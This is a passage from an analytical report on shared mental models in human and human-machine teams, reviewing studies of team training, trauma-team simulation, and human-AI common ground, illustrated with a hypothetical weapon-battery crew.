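The questionnaire results alone suggest that similar models improve performance without improving teamwork. Relatedness ratings show links of about the same size to both, which fits better with Mathieu's view that similar models improve performance by improving teamwork. The average questionnaire correlation with teamwork is −0.05, but the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.52 to 0.43, depending on the setting. Each figure in the table is based on three to nine studies, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus advise against reading much into the finer differences.

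Van Rensburg and colleagues cite a study in which team members' feeling that they shared a mental model was associated with the team's ability to keep working together, while shared models that researchers measured were associated with performance. A commander who wants to predict a crew's performance should therefore not rely on the crew's own impression of how well its members understand each other.

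### Whether the shared model is the cause

The pooled correlation of about 0.30 between model similarity and performance could arise even if similar models did nothing for performance. Good communication might both make members' models more similar and improve the team's performance. If communication correlated 0.55 with each, similarity and performance would correlate 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30. Differences in members' ability could produce the same correlation.

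The army assigned soldiers to teams at random, which gave Lim and Klein some protection against this, because the most able soldiers were unlikely to have been grouped together systematically. But random assignment evens out only the differences that existed before the teams formed. By the tenth week, some teams might have had a better sergeant or talked more after exercises, which could have improved both their models and their performance. Lim and Klein measured the models only once, before the assessment, so its results can't have shaped the models, but ten weeks of earlier successes and failures could have.

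Working together probably builds shared models, which in turn help teams work together. In the larger meta-analysis, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that what they call team cognition, which includes both shared models and knowledge divided among members, correlated 0.43 with planning and goal-setting but 0.29 with coordination during the task. Only four studies had measured planning separately. The stronger correlation with planning could arise because planning together builds shared models or because shared models make planning easier. Researchers would have to measure models and performance repeatedly to see which changes first.

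Some evidence suggests that shared models are not just a by-product of good teamwork. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus calculated that teamwork and cohesion together explained 11.6% of the variation in performance, and that adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%. Their figures also make it hard to believe that similar models help only by improving teamwork, which is what Mathieu and colleagues found in their pairs. Similarity correlated 0.33 with teamwork, and teamwork correlated 0.29 with performance. If teamwork explained the whole effect, similarity and performance should correlate about 0.33 × 0.29, or 0.10, far below the 0.30 that the studies found. This doesn't rule out other explanations that the calculation left out, such as ability.

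Experiments gave almost the same correlation (0.31) as other studies (0.32), but this doesn't show that the shared models themselves made the difference. Even when teams are assigned to a training course at random, the course may improve their skills and confidence as well as their shared models. A cleaner test would change only how similar the models are. For example, every pair could learn the same facts about a simulated battery, with both members of half the pairs studying the same manual and the members of the other pairs studying manuals that organise the facts differently. If the pairs with the same manual coordinated better, the result would be hard to explain by anything except the similarity of their models.

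Studies that never measure the models, such as the shared-display experiment mentioned earlier, can't settle the question.

Experienced crews may also lack shared models. *Battle Command Teams’ Workload, Situational*, a report on an experiment connected with the U.S. Army's Future Combat System, found the most similar and most consistent models at the command level with the least experience. The researchers couldn't tell whether doctrine, training, organisation or equipment had kept the other levels from developing shared models.

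Unpublished studies that found no effect are a smaller worry. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimated that it would take about 140 of them to bring the correlation between similarity and performance down to 0.05. Some correlation is almost certainly real, but they say they did not establish what causes it.

### When members should know different things

Crew members have limited time to learn, so learning a colleague's specialty leaves less time for other things. Suppose the sergeant and the lieutenant need 20 facts between them about the battery, the airspace and the rules, and each has time to learn 12. If both learn the same 12, their knowledge is identical, but neither knows the other eight. If they share only four facts and divide the other 16 equally, they cover all 20. Lim and Klein's formula, which divides what two people have in common by everything either has, would give the first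 crew a score of 1 and the second 0.2 (4 ÷ 20).

Choosing the four is the hard part. The lieutenant and the sergeant should both know anything that either might have to act on within ten seconds, and anything they need to predict each other, such as who calls a stop. Only the lieutenant needs to know the details of the controllers' procedures, provided the sergeant knows that he has them. Some extra overlap is worth having in case one of them is ill or busy with another call.

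Psychologists say a team has a transactive memory system when its members know different things and also know who knows what. Daniel Wegner, a psychologist, proposed the idea in the 1980s. In the 1990s, Richard Moreland and colleagues adapted it to explain why teams that had trained together outperformed teams whose members had trained separately. By their explanation, joint training can help a team even if its members don't all learn the same things.

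To score the second crew fairly, a researcher could test each member on their own 12 facts, check that together they cover all 20, and ask each which facts the other knows. The sergeant would get credit for naming the lieutenant as the person who knows a procedure only if the lieutenant did know it. In practice, researchers more often use questionnaires. One study that DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus quote used three questions, answered on a five-point scale, about whether members knew who knew what. Broader questionnaires also cover whether members trust each other's knowledge and whether the team coordinates well.

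In the larger meta-analysis, complementary knowledge of this kind correlated 0.44 with performance, compared with 0.32 for similarity and accuracy combined. The gap was wider in action teams, at 0.47 against 0.25. But part of the gap may come from the questionnaires, since a team that says it coordinates well is partly describing its performance. When researchers asked only about specialisation, the correlation fell to 0.35. Only four of the 65 studies looked at both transactive memory and shared mental models, so the comparison is mostly between different teams measured in different ways.

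### What this means for training, design and coordination

Laboratory and field studies both link shared mental models to better team performance, which gives joint training some support. But the link is weaker than the case for joint training might suggest, particularly for action teams, and researchers have not shown that it is causal. It is also no reason to teach every member everything. For a weapon crew, the findings fit best with a course that teaches both members how the weapon behaves, who calls a stop, and what each can rely on the other to know.

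All of this evidence is compatible with Shneiderman's preference for simplifying the weapon. The accuracy of teammates' mental models predicts performance at least as well as their similarity does, and people can learn a few fixed rules accurately without a long course. If the sergeant and the lieutenant both understand the battery well, their models of it will be similar even if they have never trained together. However, the sergeant won't learn from a redesigned battery whether the lieutenant speaks up when he is unsure. Among the Singaporean soldiers, models of teammates also seemed to matter, though the evidence was weaker than for models of the task.

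Cooke and her colleagues favour training crews to coordinate, and two sets of findings support them. In Mathieu's study of pairs, similar mental models helped only through teamwork, and the results on specialised knowledge support the group's objection that good teams don't need identical knowledge. The pooled figures fit less well with the idea that interaction matters more than what members know. When DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus put teamwork, cohesion and team cognition into one calculation, team cognition had a coefficient of 0.29 and teamwork only 0.11. Cooke could reply that the studies measured teamwork badly, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus do complain that researchers label and measure it inconsistently. Even so, the figures are a reason to check what a crew knows as well as how it coordinates.

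## How much training all-human teams need

Training can bring the mental models of a team's members closer together, sometimes within a day. But experiments on all-human teams don't establish how many hours a crew needs, because researchers have mostly compared one kind of training with another, or with none, and have rarely compared different amounts of the same training. Even where there is good evidence that some practice helps, the claim that teams need extensive practice is therefore largely an assumption.

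Reviewers agree that team training generally improves performance, and the National Academies committee cites a 2008 meta-analysis by Salas and colleagues as evidence. Based on that meta-analysis and two later reviews, the committee says that procedural training, cross-training and perturbation training have given consistently positive results over several decades. It adds that no method is universally accepted, because the setting and the people affect how well each one works.

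The sergeant's commander can't use an average over many courses to decide whether to book the simulator for an afternoon or a month. Comparing the courses by length wouldn't be enough either, because longer courses probably prepare people for harder jobs. A two-week course could look no better than a two-day course even if every extra day had helped.

### Repeating a procedure

In procedural training, instructors repeatedly give the team the same kinds of event and reward the standard response. A battery crew would hear a warning tone, the lieutenant would report what the controllers know about the object, and the sergeant would either press stop or let the launch go ahead. The instructor would then praise or correct them and sound the tone again. After fifty rounds, each expects the other's next move because it has always followed the same cue.

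Neither needs to know much about the other's job for this to work. The sergeant only has to know that the lieutenant will speak within a few seconds of the tone. Procedural training therefore takes few hours, but it teaches her only how he behaves in this sequence. If the controllers call about two aircraft at once, she may not know which he will mention first.

### Learning a teammate's job

Cross-training aims to give her that idea by teaching her what he does. It has three forms, each taking more time than the last. In positional clarification, an instructor tells each member what the others do. In positional modelling, members also watch their teammates work. In positional rotation, they do their teammates' jobs themselves, so the sergeant would spend part of the course talking to the controllers while the lieutenant watched the radar.

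In *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning* (1996), Volpe and colleagues randomly assigned 80 male undergraduates to one of four conditions, with or without cross-training and with a high or low workload. Cross-training made an important difference to teamwork, communication and performance. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of teams that happened to have trained differently. But 80 students make at most 40 teams, or about ten in each condition.

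Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues (1998) later tested positional rotation in *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning*. They had 40 three-person teams do a simulated radar task and found that rotation was an effective way to cross-train. It remained unclear whether teams need such thorough training.

Marks, Sabella and colleagues (2002), in *The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness*, ran two experiments with computer simulations, one with 45 teams and the other with 49. In both, cross-training made members' models of how the team interacts more alike, and shared models were linked to performance through coordination, much as Mathieu and colleagues had found with their pairs of students. But the experiments gave different results on how deep the cross-training had to go before the models improved. This is the important result for anyone planning a course,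 because describing a job takes far less time than practising it.

*The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance* (Sabella, 2000), a doctoral dissertation, also reports what is probably the first of these experiments. Sabella had 45 three-person teams of psychology undergraduates fly missions in a helicopter simulator on a personal computer. He tested clarification and modelling, the two forms of cross-training in which nobody practises a teammate's job. Cross-training made the teams' models more similar and more accurate. Accuracy predicted how well the teams coordinated, but similarity did not, and neither predicted how often or how well members backed each other up. Coordination and backup both predicted performance.

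If Sabella's result is right, cross-training helps less by getting the sergeant and the lieutenant to agree than by correcting what each believes about the other's work. One experiment with 45 teams can't establish that, and in the pooled studies discussed earlier, similarity and accuracy predicted performance about equally well. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a course by similarity alone.

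In *Improving Teams' Interpositional Knowledge Through Cross Training*, Cooke, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (2000) compared full cross-training with a "conceptual" version they devised to take less time. According to a summary by UC San Diego, full cross-training greatly improved members' knowledge of each other's positions (interpositional knowledge) and had some advantages for performance, while the conceptual version offered little benefit.

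This experiment comes closest to testing a smaller amount of training, and the smaller amount mostly failed. But the conceptual version also differed from the full one in content, so the students might have done just as badly with twice as many hours of it, and half as many hours of the full training might have been enough to get the same results.

The time needed also grows quickly with team size. If everyone learns everyone else's job, a team of *n* people needs *n*(*n* − 1) lessons. The sergeant and the lieutenant need two, a crew of three needs six, and a team of seven needs 42. If each lesson takes an hour, each member of the pair would need one hour of learning, and each member of the team of seven would need six. Larger teams therefore have a strong reason to teach only the parts of each job that affect someone else's.

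### Practising with disruptions

Both methods prepare a crew for events its instructors can foresee. In perturbation training, instructors add disruptions while the team is still learning the task. For one exercise, they might make the lieutenant pass all messages to the sergeant through a third person.

In *Training adaptive teams* (2010), Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen compared procedural training, cross-training and perturbation training. They divided 26 teams among the three methods and had each team fly nine missions with a simulated drone. Three of the missions were critical tests of how well the teams adapted. The National Academies committee based its remark that perturbation training has sometimes worked better than cross-training on this experiment.

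Those teams could have had at most six practice missions besides the three tests, so any differences in adaptability appeared after fairly little training. This suggests that what a team practises can matter as well as how long. Six varied missions might prepare a crew for an unfamiliar emergency better than sixty identical ones, although Gorman and his colleagues did not test this.

The experiment was also small, with eight or nine teams in each group. With so few teams, researchers have a good chance of detecting a difference on a single mission only if the true difference is at least about one and a half standard deviations, and useful differences between the methods could easily be smaller. An army choosing a method for a thousand crews would want the result repeated with many more teams, preferably of soldiers.

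### Six hours in a trauma room

Roberts, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *State of Science*, reviewed ways to improve teams and recommended simulation as the most effective basis for training them. Simulation suits all three methods, since instructors can repeat a drill, swap people's jobs or make something fail.

Beaugé, Kusch and colleagues (2026), in *Checklist- and algorithm-based simulation training produce comparable improvements in teamwork-related shared mental models*, studied a short simulation course for 29 trauma teams, with 186 members in all, from six German hospitals. Each team had five to nine people from a single hospital, including surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and radiology staff. All had worked in a trauma room for at least six months, and they averaged about eight years of professional experience.

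Each team trained for six hours in its own hospital's trauma room. After a briefing, the team treated a computer-controlled manikin with wax wounds. The manikin's pulse and other vital signs responded to treatment. The instructors based the five scenarios on real patients and ran each from the patient's arrival to the handover to the next department. An experienced instructor led the training with at least two assistants.

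The course also included guided review, in which the team and an instructor go back over what happened. Such a review can reveal differences in team members' understanding that the exercise hides. Suppose a battery crew stops a launch just in time, and the lieutenant then mentions that he kept quiet because he assumed the sergeant could see the airliner's identification code. The drill went well by luck, and he learns that she could not see the code only because they talk about it afterwards.

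A coin toss determined which of two formats each team received. Both formats used the same algorithm, a standard sequence for examining and treating a patient. In one format, teams also used seven checklists for stages such as preparing the team and handing over the patient. The team usually did the work first, then the leader read out each step for members to confirm. For the most urgent items, someone read out the step and the team carried it out at once.

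Before and after the course, everyone answered 26 questions about who is responsible for which task and 28 about who should communicate with whom. The researchers scored each team by how closely its members' answers matched. For most questions about responsibility, members had to name one person, and the score was the share of pairs of members who named the same one. A team of seven has 21 pairs. If five members name the team leader and two name the anaesthetist, ten pairs agree on the leader and one on the anaesthetist, so the score is 11 out of 21, or 52%.

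| Subject of the questions | Training format | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for tasks | With checklists | 61% | 74% |
| Responsibility for tasks | Algorithm only | 62% | 71% |
| Communication | With checklists | 81% | 83% |
| Communication | Algorithm only | 80% | 82% |

At the start, two members of the same team typically disagreed on nearly four in ten questions about who does what, although they were experienced and worked to national guidelines. Years of individual practice had evidently not brought them into agreement.

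Across all 29 teams, agreement about responsibility rose by about 11 percentage points and agreement about communication by about two. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because people could choose several answers to the questions about communication, so their answers overlapped more from the start and had less room to improve. But even relative to the initial gap to full agreement, the teams improved more on responsibility, closing about 28% of the gap compared with only 10% on communication. Beaugé and colleagues suggest that written protocols largely determine who does what in a trauma room, whereas communication depends more on each hospital's habits and on the situation.

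After the six-hour course, a typical pair still gave different answers to about a quarter of the questions on responsibility.

### Why an untrained group matters

Every team in the trauma study received training, so its before-and-after scores don't show whether agreement would have risen without it. The first questionnaire may have prompted colleagues to discuss who does what, and people may have read the same 54 questions more carefully the second time. Spending a day together in the trauma room, whatever they did there, might also have given them some chance to talk about how they work.

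The published figures don't show how much of the eleven-point rise in agreement on responsibility was due to the training. If untrained teams had answered the questionnaire twice, six hours apart, and their agreement had risen by eight points, the training would account for only three of the eleven points, whereas it would account for all eleven if their agreement had not changed.

The training probably did cause much of the rise. A day spent dividing up tasks in five emergencies is an obvious way to learn who does which task, and an effect of merely repeating the questionnaire should have shown up more strongly in the answers on communication. But this is a judgement about plausibility, and it doesn't show how much of the rise the training caused. A waiting list would have allowed an estimate with little extra effort. The coin toss could have assigned some teams to train this month and the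 others to answer the questionnaire twice before training next month.

Random assignment made the comparison between the two formats fair, but 29 teams were too few to make it precise. The teams with checklists gained about three points more on responsibility than the others. Based on the published statistics, the plausible range for that difference is from just below zero to almost seven points, so the checklists may have added nothing or increased the gain by more than half. The title's phrase "comparable improvements" fairly describes what the researchers observed, but they have not shown that the formats are equally good. Their instructors also noticed that some teams used the checklists more faithfully than others, which could have hidden a real advantage.

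The teams also came from only six hospitals. Teams from the same hospital share managers, habits and equipment, so five teams from one hospital provide less information than five from different hospitals. Beaugé and colleagues had too few teams in each hospital to account for this, so the results may be less certain than the statistics suggest.

### From agreement to performance under stress

The trauma teams answered their questions on tablets, away from any emergency, so the study tested what team members expected rather than what they did. A nurse may correctly answer that she should tell the team leader about a falling blood pressure, yet fail to do so while he is shouting for a scanner. The researchers acknowledge that the questionnaire may miss how people adapt when something unexpected happens or when they swap roles.

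They also measured how similar team members' mental models were, but not how accurate, so a team whose members had all learned the same mistake would have scored higher. This is unlikely in a course built on national guidelines, but it would be a more serious danger for a weapon crew whose instructors had misunderstood the weapon.

Better teamwork does not always lead to better results, either. Roberts and colleagues describe a field study of four teams in the energy distribution industry, in which how a team was organised strongly affected its members' interactions and attitudes but not its outcomes. Four teams are too few to show that there was no effect, but the study illustrates why researchers need to measure outcomes directly instead of inferring them from what happens inside the team.

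The cross-training experiments offer some evidence about pressure. Volpe and colleagues expected the benefit of cross-training to depend on how busy the team was, but found no such interaction. Sabella likewise found no sign that cross-training worked differently in more complex conditions. These results are only mildly reassuring, because being busy in a flight simulator does not expose undergraduates to the fear of killing someone, and neither experiment had enough teams to detect a moderate interaction.

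Beaugé and colleagues propose judging the trauma course by measures such as how long a team takes to complete its first examination or get the patient to a scanner, and how often it leaves out a step. An instructor could assess a battery crew in a similar way, by timing how long a warning from the controllers takes to reach the sergeant and counting how often she stops the launches she should stop and allows the ones she should allow. Testing the crew without notice at the end of a night shift would be more informative than testing it straight after the course, when the lesson is fresh.

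### Hours for the individual and hours for the team

Much of the disagreement about whether team training is extensive could come from counting different hours. The members of the trauma teams had years of professional experience and spent six hours on the course, so a trauma team takes either years or a day to train, depending on whether that experience is counted. A commander who asks how long it takes to prepare a battery crew could get both answers, which would imply very different budgets.

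The student experiments have the opposite problem, because undergraduates who have never flown a simulated helicopter have to learn their own jobs as well as their teammates'. If the cross-trained teams get extra time, they may perform better because of the extra practice with the simulator. If the researchers keep the total time equal, the cross-trained students have less time to learn their own jobs, and the experiment may underestimate what cross-training would do for people who already know theirs, such as soldiers who arrive at a crew course fully qualified.

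Trainers also cannot completely separate the two kinds of learning. The National Academies committee says that taskwork and teamwork overlap, but that a course should still aim at one, the other or a deliberate combination, because generic team training does not meaningfully improve performance. When the sergeant practises deciding whether to press stop, she learns about the battery. If the lieutenant calls out what he hears as she practises, she also learns how long he takes to speak and how sure he sounds when he is guessing.

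It is more useful to divide training hours into those that need the whole crew and those that don't. The sergeant can learn on her own how the battery classifies objects, and an instructor can teach her what the lieutenant's job involves. But she has to train with the lieutenant to learn that he is slow to interrupt. Crew hours are harder to arrange because everyone has to be free at once, so it makes sense to reserve them for what people can learn only from each other.

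Beaugé and colleagues give no price for the trauma course, but it took about 56 hours of paid time per team. The average team had 6.4 members, so six hours of training used about 38 hours of staff time, and three instructors added another 18. The total excludes the manikin, the preparation and the use of a trauma room that might be needed for a patient.

Training a smaller crew would save less time than the crew's size suggests. If the same three instructors taught only the sergeant and the lieutenant, the crew would spend a total of 12 hours and the instructors would still spend 18. Instructor time per trainee would rise from just under three hours to nine. A battery simulator that let one instructor run the exercise would save a good deal of instructor time, and the committee notes that digital simulations generally lower the cost of training.

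The Singaporean soldiers whom Lim and Klein studied had spent ten weeks mostly together, on the army's timetable, before anyone measured their mental models. Without earlier measurements, we can't tell how much of that time the teams needed. Their models may have stopped converging in the third week, or may still have been converging in the tenth.

### What each further hour would add

A dose-response curve would show how much a team improves with each additional hour of training. None of the experiments described here provides one.

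The trauma study measured agreement at only two points in time, which is too few to show the shape of the learning curve. Agreement on responsibility rose from about 62% to about 73% in one day. If teams gained 11 points every day, they would reach 90% during the third day. If they instead closed 28% of the remaining gap to full agreement each day, they would reach 90% at about the end of the fourth. If most of the gain came from clearing up a few obvious misunderstandings in the first two scenarios, they might never reach 90%, and the last three scenarios may have added little. Measuring agreement after every scenario would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, though answering the same questions six times could itself have changed the answers.

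A proper test would randomly assign crews to different amounts of the same course, such as zero, six, twelve, twenty-four or forty-eight hours, and then give them all the same unfamiliar emergency. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two amounts of training, researchers would need about 64 crews for each amount, or 320 in total. With trauma teams of average size, that would be about 2,000 people. Fitting one curve to all the results would take fewer crews, but probably still many more than the 26 teams in Gorman's experiment or the 29 in the trauma study.

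An army could avoid some of this by setting a standard of performance instead of a number of hours, and training each crew until it met the standard. Fast learners would finish early, and the records would show how long crews typically took. But a standard strict enough for a weapon takes a long time to check. A crew that makes a mistake in 14% of emergencies still has about a 5% chance of handling 20 simulated emergencies in a row without one, so passing such a test is weak evidence of a low error rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the crew would have to handle about 300 in a row without a mistake. At two minutes each, that is ten hours of testing, and the emergencies would have to vary enough that the crew was not just repeating a memorised drill.

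## Whether a machine can hold its side of a shared model

When a trauma team trains together, the nurse and the surgeon can each learn what the other expects, and their expectations become more alike. A machine may be unable to adapt in this way. Engineers have built machines that keep some representation of the people they work with, and a few experiments suggest that this helps. But the evidence that teams do better when a person's model and a machine's model agree is thin, and the operator of a weapon with fixed behaviour has to do nearly all the learning.

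### What it would mean to share a model with a machine

Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen (2011), in *Shared mental models*, analysed the concept in a way that applies equally to people and software. As *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* describes their account, two models are shared to the extent that they give the same answers to the same questions, whether those answers come from a brain, a list of rules or a neural network. The answers don't have to be numbers, as long as there is a sound way to tell whether two of them mean the same thing.

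This definition lets researchers compare what a person and a machine expect without deciding whether the machine understands anything. Suppose a researcher puts ten questions to the sergeant and to the battery's software. Eight are about the battery and the sky, such as whether the battery will fire at a steeply descending object. Two are about the sergeant, such as whether she will consult the lieutenant before pressing stop, and the software cannot answer these. If their answers match on six of the first eight, they agree on 75% of the questions both can answer but only 60% of all ten. Reporting only the 75% would hide the software's lack of any model of the sergeant.

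A single score also gives every question equal weight. Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues, in *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance*, argue that some parts of a team's model matter more to performance than others, depending on the circumstances. During an alarm, knowing that the stop button works only until the launch could matter more than the other nine answers combined.

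### Two models and the agreement between them

In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, a Microsoft Research paper, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people's mental models, machines' representations and the observable compatibility of their actions. Improving one need not improve the others. The sergeant, for example, could come to understand the battery perfectly while its software still represented almost nothing about her.

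The battery's software does represent something about its operator. The engineers made the battery launch unless she presses stop, which in effect assumes that she is watching, that ten seconds are enough for her to decide, and that she agrees if she does nothing. The software applies these assumptions on every shift, even when she is on the phone. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* treats built-in assumptions about how teammates behave as fixed parts of a machine's team model. In this minimal sense, even a simple weapon has a model of its operator, though the weapon cannot revise it. Most AI systems designed for a specific task make no inferences about the people who use them.

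The review proposes a two-way account of how a person and a machine could come to share a model. In this account, each partner's model depends on what it starts with, the task, the designers and the other partner. As the two work together, their predictions converge, and the shared model consists of the parts that lead both to expect the same things. In a larger team, the same relationship repeats for every pair. The sergeant, the lieutenant and the battery form three pairs, two of which include the battery.

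These influences are very unequal in practice. The sergeant arrives with years of experience with other equipment and people, while the battery may start with only what its designers gave it. The designers can specify everything the battery does, but they can influence the sergeant only through her training and the display. So when an operator's expectations match a machine's, she has often just come to agree with its designers.

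### Robots that share a store of knowledge

In 2017 Matthias Scheutz and colleagues proposed, but did not build, a detailed framework for giving robots the kinds of knowledge that human teammates use. A robot would store what each team member can do and tends to do, what each is doing now, who must obey whom, what the equipment is for and who has which role. It would update this store from what it perceived and inferred, and adjust its behaviour to fit. The framework also uses heart rate to estimate how hard people are working, so that robots can identify who needs help. If the sergeant seemed overloaded, a battery built along these lines might send its warnings to the lieutenant as well.

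Three years later, Gervits, Thurston and colleagues tested part of the framework in a virtual spacecraft (*Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*). Each participant marked landmarks on a map as a rover announced them, once a minute. Meanwhile, tubes in the ship's three wings kept breaking. The participant had to switch off each broken tube and have one of two robots repair it. The robots looked for damage on their own but also obeyed spoken orders.

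For half the participants, the two robots shared one store of knowledge, so each robot's choices took into account where the other was and what it had repaired. For the rest, each robot had its own store, and participants could tell each robot what the other was doing but generally didn't.

| Average result | Separate stores | Shared store |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks marked correctly | 63% | 81% |
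| Damaged tubes repaired | 35% | 54% |
| Time the task lasted (longer is better) | 516 seconds | 689 seconds |
| Time to repair a tube | 160 seconds | 138 seconds |

The difference in repair time could easily be due to chance, but the other differences are large. Robots with separate stores often ended up in the same wing, or travelled for half a minute to a wing the other had just dealt with. Participants whose robots shared a store did not report a lighter workload. They seem to have spent the effort they saved on the map.

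Each group had only 13 people. Gervits and colleagues recruited 36 people and excluded ten, eight of them for either finishing the task almost as soon as it could end or marking no landmarks correctly. The researchers took these results as a sign that the eight had not followed the instructions. But excluding people because of their results can distort a comparison even when the original groups were random, since the robots' set-up may have affected who did badly.

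The bigger limitation is that the robots shared a model only with each other. Gervits and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a model shared by robots and people for later work. They did not represent what the participant knew or measure her mental model. An air force might get a similar benefit by linking two batteries so that they don't both fire at the same missile, but the sergeant could still misunderstand both batteries.

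### A virtual character as a teammate

Hanna and Richards (2018) paid more attention to the human side. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* reports that they studied people working with intelligent virtual agents, which are software characters that communicate through words and non-verbal signals. Both kinds of communication were associated with better shared models. Words mattered more for the teamwork model, and non-verbal signals for the taskwork model. People who reported better shared models also trusted the character more, and those who trusted it more were more committed to the task. All of these were positively correlated with the team's performance.

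However, the participants rated the shared understanding themselves. Someone who enjoys working with a character may rate understanding, trust and commitment highly without being able to predict what the character will do. Because the character looked human, people also expected it to behave like a human, which could make their predictions worse. Unlike a battery crew, which has ten seconds, the partners worked at different times and could watch each other's progress.

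### Why the 2022 review found no link to performance

The review concluded that no one had yet shown a quantitative link between any version of a human-AI shared mental model and better team performance. The right measurements were missing, so sharing a model may still help. To find such a link, researchers would need to score how closely each person's expectations matched the machine's and test whether teams with higher scores performed better, as Lim and Klein did with soldiers.

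None of the earlier work had done this. Scheutz's framework could not check a robot's model of a person against what that person knew. Gervits compared two types of robot but did not score how closely robot and human agreed. Hanna and Richards had scores, but these came from people's own impressions. The review identified no study that had taken measurements from both the human and the AI members of a team.

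Part of the difficulty is practical, because researchers can't interview a machine such as a radar to find out what it knows. If a machine stores its knowledge as explicit statements, researchers can read them, but getting a deep-learning system to explain its predictions was still a largely unsolved problem in 2022. The review suggests asking the human and the machine direct factual questions about the task and the team, or recording what each does with the controls.

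A researcher could easily test how well the battery's sergeant predicts the software by running it through a hundred simulated tracks, noting when it fires, and asking the sergeant to predict each result. Testing the reverse would require software that predicts what the sergeant will do, which most weapons would not have.

### Evidence since 2022

In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies, published between 2007 and 2024, of people working with autonomous agents. They found that the research concentrated on how such teams divide roles and develop, including how they build shared mental models. Much less of it covered how teams form or improve over the long term.

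The closest available evidence is Walsh's (2023) Georgia Tech doctoral dissertation, *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*. Walsh varied the correctness of task models and the completeness of team models to test whether the work of collaborating should fall on the user, the machine or both. She reports that shared models made decisions faster and more accurate. Performance improved when the user and the machine each had a model of the other, but the effects were mixed when only one did.

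If this result holds up, a machine that models its user adds something that a well-informed user can't supply alone, which weakens the case for leaving all the adapting to the operator. But the result comes from one dissertation on decision support, where the software advises and the person decides. It may not apply to the battery in automatic mode, where the software decides and the sergeant can only interrupt. Software could also help by fitting its advice to a user's habits, even if the user's model of the software is poor. To show that agreement between the two models matters, researchers would have to measure it separately from how much the software helps.

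Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) noted in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* that the quantitative link was still missing. In their experiment, also at Georgia Tech, participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars with advice from an "AI" mission computer. The experiment is useful here because the researchers had set the computer's answers in advance. Some participants saw only charts of the proposed trajectory. Others first saw the positions of satellites, the weather and the planned angle of entry, and judged for themselves whether conditions were safe.

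In one phase, 90 people worked with a computer that always judged the trajectory correctly. In the other, another 90 worked with one that was right 60% of the time and failed under a particular condition that they had to discover. People who saw the surrounding conditions first made better judgements, were better at telling when the computer would fail, and trusted it more appropriately.

Agreement did not guarantee accuracy here either. Someone who agreed with the computer in all ten second-phase scenarios would have shared its model perfectly, by Jonker's definition, but would have been wrong in about four of them.

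### Predicting a person the machine has not worked with

A battery may have a different operator on every shift, so its software can't rely on months of practice with one person. To predict what a newcomer will do, it would need a model of operators in general, which engineers could build from records of past behaviour. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* describes a family of methods, called inverse reinforcement learning, that infer which goals would best explain people's observed behaviour. Engineers mostly use these methods to make machines imitate experts, but they could also help a machine anticipate what someone will do next. One such program predicted human driving more accurately than two simpler methods.

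A machine's training partners greatly affect how well it works with people. Two copies of a program that train only with each other can develop habits that work well between them but confuse a person. Training with a wide variety of simulated partners based on real people should reduce this problem, but the simulated partners are only as good as the records used to build them. Records of a thousand quiet shifts would show how operators behave when nothing happens, and would contain few examples of anyone stopping a launch.

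Other programs try to infer what a particular person knows or believes, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind. For example, if Alice sees Bob put money in his pocket, the program concludes that she knows where the money is. Older programs, built from logical rules, had some success but broke down easily and didn't scale to larger problems. Newer ones that learn from data look more promising. A battery with this ability might detect that the sergeant had not noticed an airliner and draw her attention to it. But this model of her situation awareness would not show whether she understood how the battery classifies airliners.

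A machine that can predict its operator can also change its behaviour to suit her, so improving its model of her can give her more to learn about it. According to the review, earlier research on automation that adjusted to its users' workload had mixed results. The researchers broadly agreed that such a system should change sparingly and make each change clear at the time, and that users needed training to understand the changes. Suppose the battery took over more of the work whenever its software classified the sergeant as tired. She would have less to do, but she would also have to predict when it would take over.

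### Common ground with language models

A language model seems better placed than a radar to share a mental model with someone, because the person can ask it what it means. Researchers who study conversation use the term "common ground" for knowledge that people share and know they share. People maintain it by asking about anything unclear and correcting misunderstandings as they arise.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether this happens between a person and an AI model. Forty people each worked with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 on a practice puzzle and then four more. One partner could see a pattern of four pieces. The other had to reproduce it from text messages, choosing from 24 pieces, many of them similar. In half the pairs, the partner giving instructions could also see the other's progress.

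Pairs with this shared view solved more puzzles than pairs without it, but neither group became more accurate with practice, even though the same pieces kept coming up. The people did adapt, and some began to use the model's labels for the pieces, such as "ID16". With a shared view, they also gave shorter instructions as they went on. GPT-4.1 kept repeating long descriptions. When one participant asked whether a piece was in the right place, it replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next instruction. Another participant told it to rotate a piece and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle.

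With GPT-4.1, the partners asked for clarification and corrected each other less often without the shared view than with it, even though errors were hardest to detect without it. Earlier studies of pairs of people had found the opposite, which makes sense because people who can't see what their partner is doing have more reason to ask.

The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, so it could have missed a modest improvement with practice. The researchers also limit their findings to GPT-4.1, an older model than the GPT-5.2 they used to label the messages. A newer model might well retain the rotation. They cite two other studies from 2026 in which people and AI did settle on common names, though they doubt that using the same names proves mutual understanding.

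Better memory may not be enough for a machine to hold its side of a shared model. Lindley and colleagues argue that giving people and AI agents the same information doesn't ensure that they understand it the same way, because a plan can stay on file after the situation that gave it meaning has changed. They cite a 2026 study in which files of background information made AI agents more expensive to run without generally making them more successful. Their proposals for keeping understanding up to date are untested and come from three case studies, one of them about their own way of working.

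### What carries over to a weapon with fixed behaviour

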